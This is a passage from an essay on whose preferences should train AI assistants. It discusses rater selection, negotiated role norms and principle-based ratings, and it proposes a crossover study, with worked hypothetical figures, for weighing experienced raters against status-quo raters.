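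Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers sometimes choose annotators from the people most exposed to a possible harm. Such people have a stronger claim to protection and often know more about the harm, so in this case knowledge and standing are both reasons to choose the same people. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone affected, including the general public, as a stakeholder. Many of these people aren't AI experts, so Bachmann and colleagues expect them to need time to deliberate or organisations to represent them. They think the weights of different groups may need to vary between stages of development, and that the public should help set them, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

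### Agreeing on what the assistant is for

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training each AI system to follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate, rather than to satisfy anyone's preferences. People form preferences from their values, reasons and circumstances, so preferences are evidence of what matters to them, and exposure can change that evidence.

Raters already apply a standard to some extent, because developers usually ask them whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the ideal of a good human assistant as the standard. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what someone wants and helps her with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option. The assistant also lets her values develop without manipulating them, and won't harm other people on her behalf.

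A norm for styles A and B might require answers to mention any exception that would change what the reader does, and otherwise let users set the length. Raters would then look for missing exceptions. An experienced rater might be better at finding them, but her fondness for B would be irrelevant to the task.

People may not agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on principles is easier than ranking every possible outcome, and that people can use different systems where their choices hardly affect anyone else. Where the effects on others are large, they hope for agreement on at least minimal safety standards. They would also allow norms that people haven't negotiated but would hypothetically accept, though someone would have to predict what people would accept.

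Negotiated norms don't eliminate the problem of exposure, because using AI may change what people think an assistant is for. Many participants in the trials of repeated use became more willing to confide in a chatbot, and they might define its role differently afterwards. But negotiating norms at least makes such changes explicit, so people can argue about them.

Conitzer and colleagues sketch an approach that combines norms with ratings. Raters would explain their rankings by rating how well each answer satisfies principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to score answers on each principle separately, then learn how to combine the scores. A developer could then give experienced raters more weight on whether B saves time while counting everyone equally on whether it is pleasant to read. This approach seems to best fit the distinction between knowing more and having a say, although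 someone still has to choose the principles.

### A study that could inform the weights

None of the trials described earlier had people use two assistants in turn, each for an extended period, so developers have little evidence for setting w. A crossover study, in which each person uses both assistants in a random order, would provide some.

The developer would recruit people who have used neither style and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would use A for two months, then B for two months, then A again. Another would use B, then A, then B again. A smaller group would use A throughout, to measure how much opinions change with time and repeated questions alone. Everyone would predict beforehand how each style would affect them, keep a short diary, and judge the same pairs of answers at the end of each period.

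After the second period, both switching groups have used both styles. The table uses the panel's figures of 30% and 80% to show how much support for B each explanation would produce on its own.

| Explanation | A–B–A group, now on B | A–B–A group, back on A | B–A–B group, now on A | B–A–B group, back on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People learned that B suits them | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| People prefer whatever they are using | 80% | 30% | 30% | 80% |
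| People stay loyal to what they used first | 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |

Real results would probably be a mixture. Suppose support for B is 70% among people using B and 50% among people using A, whichever they started with. The 20-point difference would then measure the effect of the style people are currently using. If that effect is equally strong for both styles, support for B without it would be about 60%. Forgetting could produce a similar pattern, as it might have for the former colostomy patients, and the diaries would help detect it.

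The researchers would have to keep surveying people who stop using their assigned style, and count them in their original group. Otherwise they would repeat the error that turned 50% into 80%. Suppose 1,000 people start, 800 answer the final survey, and half of those 800 prefer B. The true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on what the missing 200 think, so the researchers couldn't tell which style most people prefer.

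If the preference for B lasted after people returned to A, the developer would have good reason to rely on everyone who had tried both, and to treat status-quo labels as forecasts that may be wrong. If preferences followed the style in use, experience would give neither group more authority, and the developer would do better to offer both styles with an easy way to switch. Six months is long enough that a company may have replaced both assistants before the results arrive, so the study would be most useful for features that carry over from one model to the next, such as answer length or how readily the assistant agrees.
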